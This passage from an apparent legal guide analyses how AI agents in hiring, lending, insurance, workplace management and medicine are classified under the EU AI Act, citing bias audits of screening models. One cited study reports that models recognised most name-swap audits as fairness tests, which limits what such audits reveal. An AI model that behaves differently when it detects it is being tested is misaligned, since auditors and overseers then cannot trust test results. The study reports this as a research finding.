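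The difference between influence and purpose matters because Article 6(3) applies only to systems with a listed purpose, so almost any set of agents that needs the exemption already serves a high-risk purpose. If purpose alone were decisive, hardly any linked agents could be exempt. The test Freshfields describes is closer to the Act, which bases the exemption on influence over the decision. On this view, paragraph 90 excludes from the exemption only agentic systems that materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission could settle the matter in the final guidelines by correcting the cross-reference and removing the "or".

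### Four hiring agents, alone and together

Suppose a haulage company has 200 applicants for ten jobs as lorry drivers. One agent extracts each applicant's jobs, dates and licences from the CV and puts them in a table. Another checks the licences against an official register. A ranking agent orders the applicants by suitability, and a scheduling agent arranges the interviews.

| Agent | Classification alone | What would change it | Under one coordinating agent |
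|---|---|---|---|
| CV extraction | Exempt as a procedural or preparatory task | Adding suitability scores, or competence profiles that affect the shortlist | Part of a high-risk system, because it feeds the ranking |
| Licence checks | Probably exempt if it only reports what the register contains | Rejecting applicants or giving them risk scores | Part of a high-risk system, because it determines who is ranked |
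| Ranking | High-risk, because it evaluates and profiles applicants | No human approval step would help | High-risk |
| Scheduling | Probably outside the listed use if a recruiter has chosen whom to invite | Choosing who gets an interview | Part of a high-risk system unless genuinely separable |

The licence checker is the hardest agent to classify on its own. Its report can end an application, since nobody can lawfully drive a lorry without the right licence, and a false report of an expired licence could cost a qualified driver the job. However, the agent only states a fact, which the law makes decisive. The European Commission accepts that tools which present facts without evaluating them may fall outside the listed use. The provider's case is stronger if the recruiter can see the register entry and ask the applicant about a mismatch. The provider has little case left if the agent sends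 the rejection itself, because the agent then filters applications.

Suppose the company puts all four under a coordinating agent and tells it to arrange 20 interviews. The coordinator has the CV data extracted, removes applicants without a valid licence, sends the remaining applications to the ranking agent and tells the scheduling agent to invite the top 20. Together, the agents form a single high-risk system. Its provider must test the extraction and licence checks along with the ranking, which is reasonable because an applicant whose licence number is misread is removed before the ranking.

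The scheduling agent might still be separable if it is an ordinary calendar tool that receives a final list of names. That argument fails if the agent gives an applicant's place to the next person in the ranking after 24 hours without a reply, because it would then be deciding who gets an interview.

The company could also remove the ranking agent and have a recruiter read all 200 applications. The coordinator would run the extraction, report the licence results without rejecting anyone, and arrange interviews with the people the recruiter chose. If the licence reports count as mere facts, the agents together have no material influence on the decision and can be exempt. Under a literal reading of paragraph 90, they would still be high-risk because they are linked. Until the Commission clarifies the paragraph, a provider that relies on the exemption here should record why the agents' joint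 output leaves the assessment to the recruiter.

### The written assessment and the register

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, explain why the system has a listed use, identify the ground or grounds that apply and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can request the document at any time. The duty to document the assessment starts at the same time as the other high-risk rules for Annex III uses.

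The provider must also register the system in the EU database, although the AI Omnibus shortened the entry. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full list in Annex VIII, from which the European Parliament and Council of the European Union deleted two items: a short summary of the reasons for the exemption and the member states where the system is available. The provider still has to enter:

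- its name and contact details, and those of any representative or other person who submits the entry
- the system's trade name and intended purpose
- the ground or grounds on which it relies
- whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled

Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but calls for simpler and more proportionate requirements. The provider must keep the registration entry up to date. If an update adds suitability scores to an exempt extraction agent, the agent no longer qualifies for the exemption, so changing the entry is not enough.

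### Penalties, and whether providers should judge themselves

*Article 80* of the EU AI Act requires a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a provider wrongly claimed the exemption to evaluate the system. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, even if the case began in one country.

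A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements, it faces a fine even if it then complies. Article 80 refers to Article 99 for the amount. The middle tier of fines most likely applies, because a provider that misclassifies a system breaches its high-risk duties. Intent may be difficult to prove, but a written assessment that calls an agent "preparatory" would be damaging evidence if the provider's advertisement promises the ten best candidates.

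The company that decides whether the exemption applies also saves money by claiming it, and no authority checks the claim before launch. If the claim is an honest mistake, the provider may only have to comply late, while people who lost a job or benefit in the meantime may never learn that the agent was high-risk. The deployer will usually have followed the provider's classification and left out the oversight that could have caught the mistake.

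It makes more sense to let providers decide whether their systems are exempt and have authorities inspect the doubtful cases, as Article 80 does, than to require official approval in advance. The Act lets providers of most Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so requiring approval for exemptions would subject a CV converter to a stricter outside check than an agent that ranks candidates. But inspection works only if authorities have the staff to look for errors and enough information to choose where to look.

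The Omnibus reduced the information available in the register. An authority can search it for hiring products whose providers claim they perform preparatory tasks, but must request each assessment to learn the reasons. A trade union or rejected applicant can see the claimed ground but has no right under Article 6(4) to the reasoning behind it. Since providers must write down their reasons anyway, leaving a short summary out of the register saves them very little work. An employer buying an exempt agent can at least make the full assessment a condition of purchase, and should be wary of a vendor that refuses.

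## Credit, insurance and other financial decisions

Point 5 of Annex III covers access to essential services, and two of its four entries concern finance. Point 5(b) lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) lists systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

Banks and insurers already use AI widely. According to the European Banking Authority's press release *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026), 99% of banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area use AI, up 26 percentage points since 2023. The compliance news site GRIP reports that about 65% of European insurers use generative AI, based on a survey of 347 insurers by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. Neither figure shows how many of these systems are used to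 make decisions about customers.

### Creditworthiness and credit scores

The European Commission interprets evaluating creditworthiness as assessing a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations. The assessment may use financial evidence, such as income and past payments, or demographic evidence, such as age, education and place of residence. A credit score represents that creditworthiness and can be a number, a ranking or a label. An agent that reads a customer's bank statements and writes "low risk" at the top of the file has therefore produced a credit score, even if it calculated nothing.

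Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score is enough for point 5(b), even if the company that produces the score is not the one that relies on it. A credit bureau's scoring system is high-risk if the bureau passes the scores to a bank that grants mortgages or to a landlord who uses them to choose tenants.

The Commission limits the category to financial resources and essential private services that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. These include housing, electricity, telecommunications, bank accounts, payment services, mortgages, higher credit card limits, and both ordinary and publicly subsidised loans. It excludes share purchases, margin credit (borrowing against securities the customer already owns), complex financial instruments, premium credit cards and special loans such as those for travel.

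A provider that relies on this limit must show the market surveillance authority that its system is intended solely for non-essential services. A bank's general personal-loan agent is therefore high-risk even if many customers spend the money on holidays. An agent that only approves instalment plans at a travel agency's checkout could fall outside the high-risk category.

The travel agency should be cautious, because the limit has a weak basis in the Act. The word "essential" appears in the heading of point 5 but not in point 5(b). Recital 58 justifies point 5(b) by people's access to financial resources *or* essential services, and a travel loan is a financial resource. The Commission acknowledges that margin credit can determine access to financial resources, yet excludes it. The limit is sensible policy, since losing a mortgage does far more harm than losing the chance to speculate with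 borrowed money, but a court could read the text more broadly.

### Where the credit category ends

Setting an interest rate does not count as evaluating creditworthiness. Suppose one system scores applicants and a separate pricing agent turns the score, the loan term and the bank's funding costs into a rate. The European Commission places the pricing agent outside point 5(b) even though it uses the score. However, a single system that scores applicants and sets their rates in one integrated process is high-risk.

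The borrower may not see much difference. On a €12,000 loan over five years, a rate of 12% instead of 6% adds about €2,100 in interest, and a high enough rate excludes people as effectively as a refusal. Pricing also has to be separate from the lending decision in practice. If the bank rejects everyone whose calculated rate exceeds 15%, the pricing agent is helping to decide who gets a loan, and would probably count as high-risk under the Commission's rule on linked agents.

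The fraud exception covers an agent that looks for forged identity cards or altered payslips. Fraud detection must be its main purpose, and it must look for anomalies rather than assess whether the applicant will repay. The agent stays outside the high-risk category even if the bank later uses its findings in the credit assessment. A vendor might try to exploit the main-purpose test by selling a scoring tool as a fraud detector that also forecasts repayment. That should fail, because the Commission says elsewhere that a system with a listed purpose is high-risk whatever its main purpose is. An honest applicant who is wrongly flagged for fraud can still be refused the loan, and the high-risk rules offer no protection against this.

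The exception for detecting financial fraud does not cover checks against money laundering and terrorist financing, because the Commission does not regard them as fraud detection. These checks usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway. For example, an agent that traces the source of a customer's deposit does not assess whether the customer will repay. It becomes high-risk if the bank links it to the scoring system and also intends it to help evaluate creditworthiness.

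Point 5(b) refers to natural persons, so an agent that only analyses a limited company's accounts for a loan is not high-risk under this point. A sole trader, however, is a natural person. Lenders to small firms also often ask the owner for a personal guarantee, and an agent that assesses whether the owner could pay is evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness.

An agent that monitors a loan for early signs of default after the bank has paid it out is not high-risk if its sole purpose is to help the bank manage its own exposure. If the agent also decides which customers get a higher credit card limit, it falls within point 5(b). Agents that only value collateral, such as a car, fall outside that point, as do agents that handle complaints without reassessing the applicant.

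The Commission also excludes agents that help people apply, for example by explaining the terms on a form. The exclusion still applies if the agent gives feedback on how particular answers may affect the chance of approval. To do this well, the agent needs some estimate of how the bank will judge the applicant. A general tip, such as that a longer repayment period lowers the monthly cost, may be harmless. But if the agent tells a customer that someone with their income has a 5% chance of approval, it has in effect scored them, and if the customer then gives up, the bank's refusal statistics won't include them. A provider that wants to rely on the exclusion should keep such feedback general.

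### Life and health insurance

Risk assessment under point 5(c) means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse, revoke or deliver cover, and on what terms. Pricing means determining the premium. Although the Act joins the two with "and", the European Commission considers either enough to make a system high-risk. An agent that reads a life insurance application and uses age, health and occupation to estimate the probability of death is high-risk. So is one that forecasts the medical costs of a risk group and adds a profit margin to set each member's premium.

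A life insurer therefore has less room than a bank to avoid high-risk classification by separating its systems. Its pricing agent stays in the category even if another system does the risk assessment. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception either. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a guide by the law firm William Fry, explains that adding a fraud check to a risk-assessment system does not change that system's classification. The check falls outside the high-risk category only if it is a separate system with a distinct purpose.

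The Commission's definition of life and health insurance includes accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, and credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. Motor and home insurance fall outside the high-risk category. Designing new products also falls outside it, because it does not involve assessing individual customers.

The exclusion of motor and home insurance from the high-risk category is a concern. For example, an agent that doubles a young driver's premium can make it impossible for the driver to get to work. In a response to EIOPA, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) noted that AI in motor and home insurance might affect access to essential services and asked whether such AI needs stronger governance.

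The Commission includes personal pensions under point 5(c) where they can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), responding for the pensions sector, objects that point 5(c) does not mention pension products and that guidelines cannot add them. The objection is convincing for products that are not otherwise life insurance, because the list is closed and a pension's importance to its owner is not enough to add it.

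### When an agent refuses a health claim

The European Commission does not regard managing health insurance claims as high-risk. Claims management involves checking whether a claim is valid or how much the insurer owes, which the Commission distinguishes from assessing risk and setting prices. For example, an insurer's agent is managing claims when it compares a surgeon's report with the policy and refuses to pay €9,000 for a knee operation because the policy excludes existing injuries.

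This is probably the right interpretation of point 5(c). Risk assessment estimates what may happen to a customer, while a claims check applies a contract to something that has already happened, and lawmakers listed risk assessment but not claims checks. The argument is not conclusive, because the heading of point 5 covers the *enjoyment* of services as well as access to them, and the Commission's definition of risk assessment includes decisions on whether to deliver cover. The Commission also accepts that a claims decision may affect the enjoyment of health insurance. Still, the objection to adding pensions through guidelines also applies to claims.

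The gap is much harder to justify as policy. The patient bought insurance so that the insurer would pay for treatment, and a wrong refusal can do more harm than a premium that is 10% too high. If a public authority's agent made a similar decision about healthcare benefits, point 5(a) would cover it. AAE (2025) supports distinguishing high-risk systems from others, but names claims automation among the uses outside the high-risk category that could still significantly affect consumers.

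The industry federation Insurance Europe points out that existing law already requires fair and efficient handling of claims and complaints. In August 2025, EIOPA (2025) also published an opinion on AI governance and risk management. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the opinion leaves life and health pricing to the AI Act and covers the sector's other AI systems. An agent that handles health claims therefore comes under the opinion. These rules make the omission of health claims from Annex III less serious, but they don't require a conformity assessment before an agent starts handling claims. The better remedy is for the Commission to add health claims to the annex through a delegated act under Article 7, which would give the change a proper legal basis.

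A claims agent might conclude that the patient concealed an old injury, and then cancel the policy or raise the premium at renewal. These decisions go beyond the claim, and they would make the agent high-risk because the Commission's definition of risk assessment includes revoking cover and changing its terms. The insurer would often be the provider as well as the deployer, because insurers mostly develop their AI systems in-house, according to EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025).

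### The dispute over simple statistical models

Many lenders and insurers use generalised linear models, which add up weighted factors to reach a result. A common type in lending is logistic regression. It first calculates a total:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is its weight. The model then converts the total into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the weight for missed payments is 0.7, each missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default. Anyone with the list of weights can see how the model calculated the probability.

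The European Central Bank wants linear models for credit scoring excluded from the high-risk category. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) argues that the strict rules are mainly meant for complex or self-learning "black boxes", while banks already use linear models under close supervision. In April 2026, EIOPA made a similar request for life and health insurance that also covered generalised additive models, which allow a factor such as age to have a curved effect. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) reports EIOPA's argument that insurers have used linear models since the 1980s and that these models are not autonomous.

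AAE (2026) supports EIOPA and goes further, arguing that linear models do not meet the definition of an AI system. It cites guidelines the Commission published in February 2025, but the requests to the Commission suggest that the point is not settled. The reasons for the AI Omnibus given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* do not mention these models, and EIOPA wrote to the Commission again on 10 July 2026 (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026). Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, expects the final guidelines on high-risk classification to decide whether the Act covers life and health pricing models.

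The transparency of such models is a good reason to make the duty to explain them easy to meet, but it does not remove the other risks. A formula that anyone can read can still disadvantage an ethnic minority if the lender gives postcodes a large weight. Recital 58 mentions discrimination and financial exclusion, which do not depend on how complicated the model is.

The dispute may matter less for agents than it first appears, because the ECB would exclude linear models only as stand-alone techniques. It would still assess a more complex system as a whole if that system contains a linear model. In a lending agent, a language model might read the payslip, extract the income and pass it to a logistic regression. If the language model reads €1,900 as €1,090, the score will be wrong even though the regression is fully explainable.

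### Banks' capital models

Recital 58 says that AI systems should not count as high-risk when EU law provides for their use in calculating capital requirements. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much they need. Under this internal ratings-based approach, a bank might estimate that a €12,000 loan has a 2% probability of default and that it would lose 45% of the money if the borrower defaulted. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.45 × €12,000, or €108.

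But banking law requires these internal ratings to play an essential role in approving credit. Supervisors want the bank to show that it takes its estimates seriously by relying on them when its own money is at stake. The same 2% estimate may therefore determine both how much capital the bank must hold and whether the customer's application is approved.

According to the European Commission, a bank's system is high-risk if it both calculates capital and scores applicants. If a separate scoring system takes the capital model's output as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. The legal requirement to use internal ratings in lending does not by itself make the capital model high-risk. Providers and authorities have to identify the boundaries between systems case by case, by looking at the components, functions and connections. The same principles apply to insurers' internal capital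 models.

Under the draft guidelines, a bank does not put a new system into service by testing a change to an approved capital model outside live operations, as long as the supervisor has not yet approved the change. Banking law already defines which changes are material, and the Commission considers that definition relevant to whether an older scoring system has changed enough to lose its exemption under Article 111(2). Banks therefore have more guidance than other providers, although the definition concerns capital models rather than agents.

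### Two kinds of supervisor

The ECB supervises banks' soundness, while market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. The ECB warns that the two could give a bank conflicting instructions about closely connected models, probably at different times. For instance, a banking supervisor might want the bank to keep a variable that predicts defaults well, while a market surveillance authority might object that it disadvantages older applicants. Sharing information would help, but the ECB acknowledges that it would not remove the conflict.

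Information currently goes mainly from national market surveillance authorities to the ECB. Those that belong to the euro area's banking supervision system must tell the ECB about findings that may matter for its work. The ECB asked lawmakers for an explicit legal basis to pass information back, such as how a bank governs its AI systems. The recitals of the AI Omnibus do not mention this request. EIOPA separately asked that the European financial supervisory authorities have a formal role in the AI Office's guidelines on financial services.

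To reduce duplication, the Act treats a bank that meets comparable duties under financial services law as complying with certain AI Act duties, including those on monitoring high-risk systems and keeping their logs. The ECB welcomes this but points out that banking supervisors generally will not, or cannot, pursue breaches of the AI Act. A clean report from a banking supervisor therefore does not prove that a lending agent treats applicants fairly. Deployers of systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment.

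### Classifying the lending agent

The car-loan agent can now be classified step by step. In this version, it also answers the customer's questions, checks the documents for fraud and sets the interest rate.

| Step | If a separate system did only this | Within the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about the loan | Outside point 5(b) | Does not trigger point 5(b) |
| Collects payslips and bank statements | Outside, or exempt as preparatory | Supplies the data for the score |
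| Checks documents for forgery | Outside, under the fraud exception | Does not take the agent out of point 5(b) |
| **Scores the applicant** | **High-risk** | **Brings the agent within point 5(b)** |
| **Sets the interest rate** | Outside, even if it uses the score | **Within point 5(b), because scoring and pricing are integrated** |
| Pays out or refuses | Depends on whether it also assesses the applicant | Carries out the high-risk assessment |

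The scoring step would make the agent high-risk even if the bank removed all the other steps. The European Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose, so the provider would have to test how the agent reads payslips but not prove that it explains the bank's opening hours correctly. If the agent also offers credit life insurance and sets the premium from the customer's age and health, it falls within point 5(c) too.

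The bank could move the forgery check to a separate system. That system would stay outside point 5(b) even if it sends its findings to the lending agent, because point 5(b) excludes fraud detection. The rule on linked agents limits the Article 6(3) exemption for listed uses, so it would not affect a separate fraud system, which has no listed use.

If the bank buys the credit score from a bureau, the bureau's system is high-risk. The bank's agent is probably high-risk too if it combines the score with the customer's income and decides whether the loan is affordable. To avoid that classification, the bank would have to leave the assessment to a loan officer and have the agent only collect the documents and pass them on without comment.

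## Hiring, management and dismissal

Point 4(a) of Annex III lists AI systems that recruit or select people, and point 4(b) lists systems that manage them afterwards, including dismissing them. Point 4 covers self-employment as well as employment, so both parts apply to freelancers and platform workers. An online marketplace whose agent ranks plumbers for its customers is therefore selecting people under point 4(a), even though the customers employ nobody. An agent that compares tenders is not covered as long as it evaluates the proposals rather than the people behind them.

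### From the job advertisement to the background check

In the European Commission's draft guidelines, recruitment begins when an employer starts looking for potential applicants. An agent that targets job advertisements can therefore be high-risk before anyone has applied. If it shows an advertisement for shift managers mainly to men under 35, a woman of 50 may never learn that the job exists, and she won't appear in statistics on rejected applicants.

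An agent that advertises jobs is always high-risk if it profiles people. Without profiling, it is high-risk if it meaningfully affects access to jobs or can lead to discrimination. The Commission doesn't count image campaigns unrelated to a vacancy as high-risk, nor targeting that follows directly from a requirement of the job, such as a professional licence, nor agents that choose a website only for its content. For instance, a hospital's agent can advertise on a nursing site without being high-risk, because anyone can visit the site.

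The Commission treats analysing and filtering job applications as a continuum. An agent becomes high-risk when its analysis can restrict who reaches the next stage, even if that analysis consists of objective measurements. For example, the Commission considers a system that measures the eyesight and reaction speed of applicants for pilot jobs high-risk because the results determine who is eligible.

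A background-check agent can be exempt from high-risk classification if it only confirms a professional licence against an official register, like the licence checker for lorry drivers. An agent that combines employment gaps, debts and online activity into a "high risk" label profiles the applicant, so it cannot be exempt, even if an employee reads every file.

### What counts as influencing a hiring decision

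A recruiter's final say does not take an agent out of the high-risk category, because the Commission only asks whether the agent "appreciably influences" the decision. That phrase is not in Annex III, but the annex's wording supports it. Point 4(b) refers to systems that *make decisions* about people at work, but point 4(a) refers to systems that *evaluate candidates*, and an agent that scores a candidate has evaluated them, whoever decides afterwards.

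The time an employer saves also supports the Commission's interpretation. If 300 people apply and a recruiter needs six minutes for each application, reading only the top 30 in an agent's ranking saves 27 hours. The recruiter saves that time by not reading the other 270 applications, so the ranking alone decides the outcome for those applicants.

"Appreciably" is still a low threshold, and it is somewhat unclear how it applies to tools that only organise facts. A table that lists applicants alphabetically should fall below it. But a tool that sorts them by years of experience has in effect ranked them, and its provider would struggle to call that neutral.

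### Agents that work for the candidate

Agents that help job seekers are outside point 4(a). The Commission's examples are a tool that suggests how to adapt a CV to a particular vacancy, and one that ranks vacancies by how well they suit the candidate. In both cases the candidate starts and manages the process, the employer has no control over it, and only the candidate receives the recommendations.

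An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to job seekers is high-risk, although it may do the same calculation as a tool that job seekers control themselves. The agency's caseworkers rely on the output when deciding which candidates to refer to employers. The Commission therefore classifies these tools by who controls them and who sees their results. This works well for a stand-alone CV assistant, since a candidate can ignore its advice without the employer knowing.

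The line is much harder to apply to a job platform that serves both sides. Suppose a platform scores how well each candidate matches each vacancy, then uses that score to rank vacancies for candidates and candidates for employers. The system is high-risk because employers also receive its output. The platform could build a separate system for each side, but if employers can pay for a higher position in the candidate's list, that list works much like a targeted advertisement. A sensible test is whether an employer can influence what the candidate sees, or receives anything the tool has learned about the candidate. Many commercial platforms would fail this test because they allow at least one of the two.

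If no employer is involved, the high-risk rules won't apply, even if an agent harms its user. For example, an agent might advise women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, and those women may then earn less for years.

### What tests of screening models have found

Researchers usually test hiring models for bias by submitting the same application under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White, and the model decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, or about 21 extra invitations per 1,000 applicants. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no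 clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found less evidence of demographic bias. It again varied only the names, in 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage sent to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that survived correction for multiple testing. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equally, and 89% of the time they described the exercise in their own words as a test of fairness or bias. An audit that models recognise this often can't reveal much about how they rank applicants who differ in more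 than their names.

Names are only one clue to an applicant's identity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same but changing names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of €40,000, that is about €390 to €1,130 a year.

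Much of this gap came from the wording, since the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior role.

These findings are compatible, because a model can invite men and women equally often and still suggest different pay. A vendor's claim that its model "passed a bias audit" is therefore nearly worthless unless the vendor names the model version, the task and the groups it compared. The studies rely largely on American names and categories, so EU employers would need tests that reflect their own applicants.

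Age has received less attention. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had ten open models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. It compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose applicants over 45. It also raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

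Some of that agreement is desirable, because the post-trained models were better at matching qualifications to the job. But an applicant rejected by one biased employer can usually try another, which helps little if the other employers' agents share the bias. The Act is poorly equipped for this problem because each provider assesses its own system and cannot tell from its own tests that competitors' products reject the same people.

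### Decisions about people already at work

Point 4(b) covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a work relationship, promotion or termination. It also covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour.

The Commission defines a decision as any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects a worker's contractual position or how they work. An agent can therefore make a decision about a qualified employee by never putting them forward for promotion. The definition also covers decisions that a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the agent's output.

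Day-to-day arrangements remain outside the high-risk category. The terms of a work relationship are the elements without which one side might not have agreed to it, such as pay, working time, leave and rest periods. Refusing a leave request or significantly changing someone's regular hours affects those terms. Assigning a desk or moving a lunch break within a shift does not, provided the total break time stays the same. Moving one shift by an hour is also an operational adjustment, but if an agent does so every week, the worker no longer has regular hours. The draft has no rule for adding up such small changes, so a provider should judge the agent by their combined effect.

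Termination includes dismissal, redundancy and an AI-driven refusal to renew a fixed-term contract. An agent that only reminds a manager that a contract is about to expire can be exempt. On platforms, permanently suspending a worker's account counts as termination, and long or frequent suspensions may have a similar effect. The Commission describes a tutoring platform that suspends tutors for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and permanently deactivates their accounts if the low ratings continue.

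Such systems can often be wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers who get their accounts back have still lost the income they would have earned while deactivated.

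### Behaviour and neutral criteria

Task allocation is high-risk when it is based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, which include punctuality, customer ratings, response times and the share of offered jobs the worker accepts. Availability, distance from the delivery address and having a forklift permit are neutral criteria because they concern whether the worker can do the task at all.

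Behavioural criteria that look fair can still punish people for exercising their rights. Simet and Bacciarelli recount a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, without considering whether they had been ill or on strike.

Neutral criteria can also disadvantage some workers. The Commission says they must not stand in for nationality or ethnicity, or fall under EU anti-discrimination law, but it treats availability as safe. Parents of young children are often unavailable in the evening, and in many households the mother does most of the childcare. An agent that gives the best-paid shifts to the most available workers could therefore disadvantage women without using behavioural scores. The provider should check for this even if it concludes that the agent is outside point 4(b).

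### An agent that assigns shifts and flags underperformance

Suppose a supermarket uses an agent to plan shifts for 60 employees and tell the manager who is working too slowly. Monitoring the employees' performance is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, but planning their shifts generally isn't.

| What the agent does | Classification if it did only this |
|---|---|
| Fills shifts by availability and forklift permits | Outside point 4(b) |
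| Moves a lunch break within a shift | Outside, as a day-to-day arrangement |
| Gives the best-paid shifts to the employees with the highest ratings | High-risk: allocates tasks by behaviour |
| Cuts an employee's regular week from 30 hours to 20 | High-risk: changes the terms of work |
| Shows employees their own checkout speed, and nobody else | Outside, if it only supports them and puts no pressure on them to work faster |
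| Reports slow employees to the manager | High-risk: monitors and evaluates performance |
| Recommends that the manager not renew a contract | High-risk: affects termination |

The report to the manager would be enough to make the whole agent high-risk. The Commission treats monitoring and evaluation as alternatives, although point 4(b) joins them with "and". The report would count even if it never affected anyone's pay. The exclusions cover systems that serve purely medical or safety purposes, protect company property or meet an external legal duty, but the supermarket would lose them if it also used the data to judge its staff.

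The supermarket could remove the performance reports and let the agent plan shifts by neutral criteria alone, but it would still have to watch how the agent uses its other data. If the manager asks for a plan with as few no-shows as possible and the agent can read attendance records, it will probably give fewer shifts to people who have missed work before. It would then be allocating tasks based on behaviour, even though nobody chose that criterion. Denying the agent access to the attendance records is a more reliable safeguard than telling it to ignore them.

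### Emotion recognition and automated dismissal

Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban takes precedence over the high-risk rules, so an employer cannot make such a system legal by supervising it carefully. An agent that counts how many calls a call-centre employee resolves is high-risk. If it also infers from the employee's voice whether they are irritable, so that the manager can include this in an appraisal, the employer may not use that function.

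The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not prohibit an agent from dismissing someone. Other laws limit automated dismissal more directly. The GDPR, for example, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under those rules, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, without properly informing them or giving them adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

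The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, has more specific rules for companies that organise work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers also have the right to be informed about the automated systems, to have significant decisions reviewed by a human and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). An agent on a delivery platform may therefore collect evidence about a courier, but a person must decide whether to suspend or dismiss them. The supermarket is not a labour platform, so its employees must rely on the GDPR and national employment law. The AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers further.

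Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, since *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists it alongside them. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had asked the government for a bill before the deadline.

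The delay matters because a directive is addressed to member states, so a courier normally can't enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Milan whom an agent deactivates can now rely on national rules that implement the directive, while one in Berlin has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law. The AI Act is a regulation, so its high-risk rules need no transposition, but they will not apply to either courier's platform until December 2027.

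## Medical devices and emergency triage

Most high-risk medical AI is classified under Article 6(1), which covers regulated products and their safety components, rather than under Annex III. The main product law in healthcare is the Medical Devices Regulation, and a parallel regulation covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. Article 6(1) applies only if the relevant product law requires an outside check before sale. A *notified body*, usually a testing company authorised by a member state, does this check.

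### When software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) explains how to apply this definition. MDCG, the Medical Device Coordination Group, consists of member state representatives, and its guidance is not binding. To qualify, software must do more with data than store, transmit or simply search it. It must also act for the benefit of individual patients and have a medical purpose of its own.

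An agent that reads a patient's X-ray and suggests that the patient has pneumonia is a medical device. An agent that fetches the patient's last X-ray report is not, because it only searches, and neither is one that summarises new research on pneumonia, because the summary is not for a particular patient.

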